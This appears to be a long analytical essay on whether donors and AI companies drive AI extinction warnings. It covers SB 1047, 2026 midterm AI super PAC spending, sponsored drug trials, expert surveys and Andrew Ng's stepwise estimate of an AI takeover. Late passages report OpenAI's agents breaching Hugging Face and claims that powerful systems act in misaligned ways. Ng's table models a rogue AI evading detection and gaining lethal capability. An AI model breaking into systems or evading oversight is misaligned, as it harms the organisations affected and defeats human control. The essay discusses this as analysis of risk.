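Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Much of the union's interest was in stopping AI from copying its members' voices.

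OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Reid Hoffman also opposed the bill, yet the Bull Moose Project includes his donations in its total, so that total is a poor measure of support for AI safety rules.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. According to Obsolete, the company got most of what it wanted, above all the removal of penalties for developers whose models had neither caused a catastrophe nor posed an imminent risk. Wiener also dropped a proposed new regulator and softened the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic failed to get weaker protection for whistleblowers or to make outside audits optional, but it eventually supported the bill.

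#### The conflict-of-interest accusation

In October 2024, Ng wrote that a "prominent backer" of the bill stood to gain from selling help with compliance. The description fitted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells safety tools for AI models. Hendrycks responded by giving up AI company equity worth about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, which regards the charge as trolling. Someone motivated by money would be unlikely to give up that much to rebut an accusation. But he held the equity while his organisation was promoting the bill, so he did have a conflict of interest until he gave it up.

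Opponents of the bill also had financial interests. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li published an influential Fortune article against it that did not mention she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

#### Passage and veto

The bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the State Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, dismisses this as a pretext and speculates that Newsom was repaying Ron Conway, a technology investor who lobbied against the bill and had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. Newsom's stated reason is close to Ng's view that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger.

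SB 1047 counts against the simplest form of the regulatory-capture charge. If large AI companies were using fear of catastrophe to burden their competitors, they should have wanted this bill, but three of the largest fought it. Obsolete points out that a licensing regime might have favoured established companies, as Ng said, but that no company wants more liability. OpenAI could therefore have sought an advantage from licences in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024 without contradicting itself. The companies may still have done what Ng accused them of a year earlier, but their opposition shows that a bill based on catastrophic risk need not be the work of large AI companies, although some opponents of SB 1047 continued to say that it was.

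The charge about funding is stronger. Without donors, the Center for AI Safety would have had no staff to help write a bill or lobby for it. But Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, and the legislature passed it easily after hearing both sides. The donors' money helped get the bill proposed, but the governor, who had richer friends of longer standing, vetoed it.

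### The 2026 midterms

Both sides then began spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network says it raised about $125 million in 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million with its affiliates (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

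That headline total is hard to verify. In July the tracker Citation Needed could find only $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs. Some of the rest may have gone to the network's non-profit arm, which does not have to name its donors, and some may never have arrived. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. According to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, Meta put $65 million into two committees of its own that were still dormant in June.

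The rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, which also received at least $30 million from undisclosed sources. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Anthropic's money can still help campaigns indirectly, because spending it on staff and issue advertising frees other donations for elections.

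Leading the Future and Meta thus had about three times Public First's known funds, but their side spent less on candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $27.9 million from pro-industry super PACs up to 6 November and $44.4 million from those that favour regulation. The claim that the industry side always spends more is therefore false for this election. However, the $44.4 million includes money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors who worry about who controls AI and say little about extinction.

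#### What the money bought

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

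In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage says it entered, and it ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Other groups simply attacked candidates friendly to the industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Most of those targets were Republicans, though, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

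Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. Extinction was a smaller theme, but Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, had called for a ban on superintelligent AI and warned that delay might leave people unable to act.

Some watchdogs reject the division into two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's money to that of OpenAI's and Andreessen Horowitz's leaders, and counts more than $180 million from a small group that profits from AI. On this view, the midterms were a quarrel within one industry over how the government should regulate it. The regulatory-capture charge is more plausible here than it was for SB 1047, because a leading AI company is now the largest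 known funder of a campaign for AI rules. To substantiate it, a critic would still have to find a rule Anthropic supports that burdens smaller or open-source developers more than it burdens Anthropic. Leading the Future's position is also awkward, because its backers argue, like Ng, that regulation entrenches incumbents, yet its funders include the president of OpenAI, which is an incumbent.

### Whether policy was distorted

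By the end of 2025, the safety side had won little in federal law. Congress had not passed the licensing regime that Ng feared. President Trump revoked the executive order that had used computing power to measure risk, and in December 2025 he signed another that sought to limit state AI laws. Issue One's research director told Raw Story that this was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". But attempts to limit state AI laws had failed twice in Congress, NOTUS reported. New York passed the RAISE Act, and a year after his veto Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws fall mainly on the biggest companies, so they are poor examples of the harm to small developers that Ng predicted.

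There is also little sign of the distraction Ng warned of. Concern about catastrophe did not stop California from legislating on smaller problems. Newsom signed several other AI bills around the time he vetoed SB 1047, including a ban on deepfakes, and many opponents of SB 1047 spoke well of measures against immediate harms.

Ng's June 2026 claim of victory over the extinction message fits this record well. It also weakens his charge about funding, since a campaign that lost most of its policy fights cannot have distorted the resulting laws much. But the claim may be premature. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He and Irwin attribute the change in mood to a series of incidents in which AI systems went out of control, and to voters who wanted regulation regardless of what the super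 PACs spent. Leading the Future's failure supports their view, because if money could not overcome public opinion in 2026, it is unlikely to have created it.

Critics of the safety donors can accept all these figures and still object. If it is wrong for a few rich people to steer policy through non-profits, it is still wrong when Meta spends more, and a voter may reasonably want both to stop. Critics can also argue that when the money was spent matters more than how much was spent. In 2023 few lawmakers had settled views on AI, so a modest sum could influence which dangers they heard about and which remedies seemed normal. Politico's account of the 2024 campaign gives this argument some support, since the industry's lobbyists were trying to reverse alarm that was already established.

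It is hard to say how much of that alarm resulted from the donors' money. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio would have caught lawmakers' attention anyway. The donors' influence is easier to see in the choice of remedy. Mandatory approval of the most powerful models is close to the licensing scheme that Jeff Alstott circulated in Congress in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was funding his employer, RAND. Altman also wanted licences, so the donors were not the only source of support for the idea. If Congress adopts something like it in 2027, most of the votes will be due to public anger, but people the donors funded will have helped keep the proposal ready.

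## Whether funding counts against an argument

Even if donors influenced which remedies Congress considered, that would not show whether the danger is real. Judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, a company that sells flood insurance profits from warning people about floods, but its warnings may still be correct.

Rejecting an argument solely because of who funded it is a fallacy, but funding can be good evidence when listeners cannot check a claim for themselves. A senator who can't assess a technical argument about how AI systems learn has to trust an expert, and ought to know if the expert's job depends on giving a particular answer. Funding also matters when it affects which views get heard. If donors mostly hire people who already agree with them, the public will hear more from one side than its share of expert opinion justifies,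 even if the donors never ask anyone to change a word.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how much study results differ by funding source. In 2012 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 48 studies comparing industry-funded research with other research. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. A 2017 update included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and found the same or similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

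A ratio of 1.32 is large enough to matter, but it doesn't justify ignoring sponsored trials. If half of independent trials of some treatment came out positive, about two thirds of sponsored ones would. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, three in four of the positive sponsored trials would have been positive without it.

The 2012 reviewers also found no higher risk of bias in sponsored trials, whose methods looked about as sound as those of other trials. One possible explanation for the gap is that the sponsored trials' conclusions went further than their data justified. A patient who hears only the conclusion can't correct for that the way a doctor who reads the data can.

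The analogy with AI is loose. Drug companies sell the drugs they test, whereas the main donors to AI safety work don't obviously profit if people come to fear AI. Researchers can also compare thousands of drug trials, but they can't test the risk of human extinction in trials, so they can't calculate an equivalent of 1.32 for research on AI risk. The drug trials do suggest treating the conclusions of research by donor-funded groups, and of research that AI companies pay for, with more caution than the data.

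### How far a funded campaign should move belief

A short calculation shows what a listener should do when money determines which warnings get heard. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a real risk of extinction. Donors are committed to a campaign, so she has a 95% chance of hearing it if the risk is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. She then hears it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her new estimate should be:

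(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 10.5%

Suppose a reader put the risk of AI doom at about 10%, then raised her estimate to 30% because the warnings seemed to be everywhere. When she learns that donors funded the campaign, she should return to about 10%, because she would probably have heard the warnings whether or not the risk was real, which makes the campaign almost no evidence. This supports Ng up to a point. But she should not go below 10% unless the campaign was more likely if the risk is imaginary than if it is real, and the fundraising motive that Ng attributes to non-profits is the same in both cases.

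Other evidence could change her estimate much more. If a senior researcher were four times as likely to give up a good job to warn people when the risk is real as when it isn't, seeing one do so would raise her estimate from 10% to about 31%. She would still need some caution, since there are many thousands of AI researchers and journalists write about the few who quit.

### Whether money explains the worry

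Hinton's departure from Google, which he cited in his reply to Ng, is an example of this kind. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has since made the fullest case that corporate interests do not explain the fear, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued against three versions of the theory, calling them all "clearly false": that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors.

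As part of his evidence, he pointed to people with no company to protect, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers who had left AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later estimated a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI systems reach human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

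Alexander also argued that company leaders worried about AI's dangers before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligent AI in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

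That last story supports the view that Amodei was sincere, but it complicates Alexander's conclusion by also showing a senior colleague at the same company thinking mainly about money. Like Hinton's reply, Alexander's evidence is much stronger against the claim that companies invented the fear than against the claim that some of them exploit it.

Most of these replies also concern companies, and say less about donors:

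| Evidence | Against the regulatory-capture charge | Against the funding charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton left Google to speak freely | Strong, since he had no company to protect | Fairly strong, since he was eminent long before donors took up the cause |
| Amodei was worried in 2013 | Strong on where his belief came from, weak on how Anthropic uses it now | Weak, since the debate was about the strategy of a non-profit that lives on donations |
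| Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk | Strong | Partial, since it shows he was sincere but he then started a non-profit |
| Many academics share the worry | Strong | Fairly strong, if they formed their views without the donors' help |

The non-profit in Amodei's case was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI. The 2013 debate is quite compatible with the suspicion that a small circle of donors and activists spread the idea. Concern among ordinary academics would be harder to explain that way, so surveys of them are important.

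### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences took part in the 2024 round. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted research on AI safety to have higher priority. Concern may have grown since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

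Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, describes the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says the other rounds were very similar. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered respondents about $50 each so that people with no interest in the subject would have a reason to reply.

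The survey gave each respondent one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

- from future AI advances, with no time limit (median answer 5%)
- from humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems (median 10%)
- from future AI advances within the next 100 years (median 5%)

The answers aren't very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the median for the second question should have been no higher than the median for the first. Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She also concedes that it isn't clear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind rather than disempowerment, and that the share for literal extinction may be low.

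Grace tested whether worried people were more likely to answer by looking only at respondents who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. Their median was also 5%. Researchers in industry and in academia each gave a median of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's claim that independent experts are about as concerned as those in companies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research.

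Grace's test supports the sample but weakens the answers as expert testimony, because a guess from somebody who has hardly considered a question isn't worth much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and self-preservation, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This lack of familiarity also counts against the funding charge. If donor-funded writing had persuaded these researchers, more of them should know its central concept, although they could have picked up a vaguer worry from the news.

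Survey results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the AI Impacts questions and pointed to effective altruism's focus on existential threats. The 3% in Intelligibberish's headline comes from a University College London survey with open-ended questions. The two results are compatible, since a researcher who would say 5% if asked about extinction may still name other concerns when asked what worries her.

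A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, poses a more serious challenge. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. That would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million, close to Ng's own estimate, and it fits his argument that people overestimate very small probabilities. Grace replies that only one study has found the effect. She adds that if careful thought lowered estimates so much, respondents who had thought hard about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

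The survey therefore shows that concern about catastrophe is common among researchers who work for neither the AI companies nor the safety groups, but it is poor evidence that the true risk is 5% or 10%.

### The same donors

Donors that critics complain about fund both the survey and Bengio's present organisation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for an expert survey. AI Impacts also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter and the Future of Life Institute as a past one. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

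Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that are safe by design. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Zeff's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (2025) also lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as donors.

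The dates count against money as an explanation for Bengio's views. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. His funding has also become much more varied, so it would now be hard to guess his opinions from his list of funders. A Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought the total to more than $35 million (LawZero, 2025). Canada and Germany have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, several times what private donors had given by then (LawZero, 2026). LawZero also credits support from Nvidia, which joined the industry's lobbying against strict safety rules in 2024.

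Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias in the sample and then introduce bias to satisfy funders. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that donors influenced the results, but it doesn't address how funding affects which research gets done. Money may be easy to find because some rich people care a lot about extinction, and without them there might be no large, regular survey on the subject for campaigners to quote. Readers can correct for this by checking the wording and the response rate, which AI Impacts publishes.

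### Ng's own interests

The same test applies to Ng. His AI Fund builds start-ups, and rules that made AI models more expensive or harder to obtain would hurt such companies. DeepLearning.AI sells courses to people who want to work in the field, so he also has a commercial reason to regret that fear of extinction puts students off. AI Fund published Ng's Senate statement on its website five days after the forum. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of the large companies he accuses as a group.

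Someone with Ng's interests would probably oppose licensing whether or not AI was dangerous, so his opposition should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. But his interests don't count against his reasons either. Alexander insinuates something similar when he notes in passing that Yann LeCun isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. That is no better an argument than the claim that safety researchers are worried because Moskovitz pays them.

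In his October 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng listed incentives for spreading fear, but he himself wrote that people should judge policies "based on their merits rather than hypothetical motivations". He said that he rarely made issues personal, and encouraged people to be open about their own motives. As an example, he declared his strong support for the AI community and open source, but he did not mention his investments in that passage.

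Ng only partly follows this advice. He usually accuses groups instead of individuals, and he nearly always gives reasons against the policy as well. But the same letter pointed out a conflict of interest of one backer of SB 1047, and in 2026 he again attributed extinction warnings to what companies and lobbyists gain from them. It is fair to ask why intelligent people believe something false once one has shown that it is false. Ng's claims about motive therefore depend on his argument that extinction is wildly improbable.

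### One in ten million

Ng made that argument in the Senate statement. He complained that people were appealing to authority and averaging opinions. He proposed breaking a catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the probabilities. The table shows his figures for an AI takeover in the next 100 years next to a more pessimistic set chosen for comparison.

| Step | Ng's estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
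|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and stop it | Under 1 in 100 | 50% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Under 1 in 100 | 10% |
| All three | Under 1 in 10 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

The pessimistic result, 0.5%, is 50,000 times higher than Ng's. With eight billion people alive, Ng's figure amounts to an average of 800 deaths per century, and the pessimistic one to 40 million. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and the pessimistic ones have no better support than Ng's. The method helps people find where they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement.

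Ng called the calculation hypothetical, said he had made "debatable assumptions", and asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to do it properly. His scenario is only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would have to add the others. His calculation also leaves out disempowerment that people survive, which the AI Impacts survey includes.

#### Steps that depend on each other

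Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Ng justified his second number by citing society's growing ability to identify AI risks. But if a leading system has gone rogue, that ability has probably already failed once, and other leading systems built by similar methods might share the flaw. A system that could evade those other systems would also be more likely than most to find a way to kill people.

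The effect can be large even if Ng's numbers are right on average. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control. If it does, the three steps have probabilities of 1%, 10% and 10%, and otherwise all three are practically zero. The average probabilities are then the ones Ng proposed: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100. But the chance that all three steps happen is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times his answer, entirely because the steps tend to happen together.

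#### The first step in 2026

Ng gave his lowest number to the first step. In support, he wrote that advanced AI systems were "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He also cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers sceptical of AI hype, for the view that AI was already very good at avoiding accidental harm.

Events in 2026, such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have weakened that support, because a system may well know what people want and still do something else. LawZero now says that powerful systems frequently act in "dangerously misaligned ways" and cause serious real-world incidents. LawZero raises money to solve this problem, which is a reason to discount "frequently" somewhat, but the Hugging Face breach doesn't depend on LawZero's account.

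The first step, though, requires both that a system goes rogue and that its goal involves wiping out humanity. The incidents make the first look close to certain over a century. They provide little evidence about the second, since breaking into a company's computers is very different from trying to kill everyone. Ng can still defend 1 in 1,000, but his defense now depends almost entirely on the claim that a rogue system would hardly ever adopt such a lethal goal. The number is also stricter than it looks, because it allows each model a chance of only about one in a million if developers release ten leading models a year for a century.

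Ng has already changed his mind on a related question. In the Senate statement, he argued that defenders gain the advantage when AI makes software flaws easier to find, though he saw a realistic risk if an attacker had much better AI than its target. By June 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had changed his view. How the people who had warned of the danger were funded had no bearing on whether they were right.
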